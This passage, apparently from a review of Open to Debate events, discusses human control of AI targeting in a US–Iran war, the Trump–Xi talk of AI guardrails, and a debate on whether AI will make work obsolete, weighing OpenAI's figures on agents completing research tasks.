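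By the time of the repeat, there had been a war between the United States, Israel and Iran. Open to Debate told its listeners that both sides had made heavy use of drones, autonomous systems and AI targeting. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American forces in the region, confirmed that they were using AI but said that humans made the final decisions to strike, according to CFR's event *AI Drones and the War in Iran*. Steven Feldstein, a panellist at the event, said that AI targeting in this war was unusual for its scale. Scale matters to Cooper's assurance because someone who approves hundreds of targets a day, too many to examine each one, may be doing little more than agreeing with the computer.

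Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, and that the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

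Even if put in writing, Bessent's version wouldn't settle the New York debate. Horowitz and Shanahan defended weapons that a human activates, and a government could call that person "involved". Ackerman and McDonald would need a promise about what people must still be able to do after launch.

A weapon that nobody can recall is a small example of loss of control, but the loss ends when the weapon hits something or runs out of fuel. The organisers' summary of the debate covers only weapons of this sort, not extinction or AI that resists being switched off.

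### Will AI make work obsolete?

On February 25, 2026, Donvan moderated Open to Debate's *Will AI Make Work Obsolete?* (2026) in Washington. Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 and helped popularise universal basic income, and Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared a Nobel Prize with Acemoglu, argued yes. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, and Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, argued no.

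The debate between Andrew Yang and Chris Hughes depended more on how far AI would advance than any other in these two years. The case for yes was that AI will become so efficient that it puts nearly every human job at risk. The organisers cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could take about 25% of the global labour market. The case for no was that AI will change some jobs and make workers more productive, as earlier technology did. *Andrew Yang and Chris Hughes Debate*, Open to Debate's announcement of the event, says that people have always feared that inventions would destroy jobs and that this "arguably hasn't come to pass".

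The historical argument is good evidence about machines that do some human work. It is much weaker against the claim that AI will eventually do nearly all of it, because workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines could move to work that the machines couldn't do. The other side's Goldman Sachs figure falls well short of supporting the motion, because most work would still exist if AI took a quarter of all jobs, even though the result might be a social disaster.

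The audience voted no by 62% to 21% at the end, according to Politico's *Playbook PM*. Politico did not report an opening vote, so the swing can't be calculated, and Yang and Johnson could have won under the series' usual rule if they had started with very little support. The result is also weak evidence about timelines, because the motion had no deadline. A person who expected AI to replace most workers in 2060 and a person who thought it never would might have voted differently, or might both have voted no because "obsolete" is a strong word.

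OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October, when its AI agents were given tasks from its own research that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% unaided. The figure had been 23% in March, a few weeks after the debate. Yang and Johnson could point out that the success rate in this highly skilled job had doubled in seven months. In September, OpenAI had said in *Research acceleration* that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

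Hughes and Chowdhury could reasonably reply that the agents still failed at more than half of these tasks. Researchers presumably hand over the tasks they think an agent might manage, so a 46% success rate doesn't mean that agents can do 46% of the job. Success varied widely, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An employer can't do without a researcher while AI fails at an essential part of the work. The median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or around $600,000 over 250 working days, so the company is spending a great deal to help its researchers and is not yet replacing them.

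On balance, the figures make a confident "no" harder to defend than it was in February, at least for work done on a computer. They give much less information about nurses, builders or drivers. One reader commented under the episode that debates about AI and jobs focus on people with degrees, and asked what would happen to everyone else. Open to Debate's list of topics discussed includes self-driving cars, education and the unemployment rate, but not loss of control or extinction.
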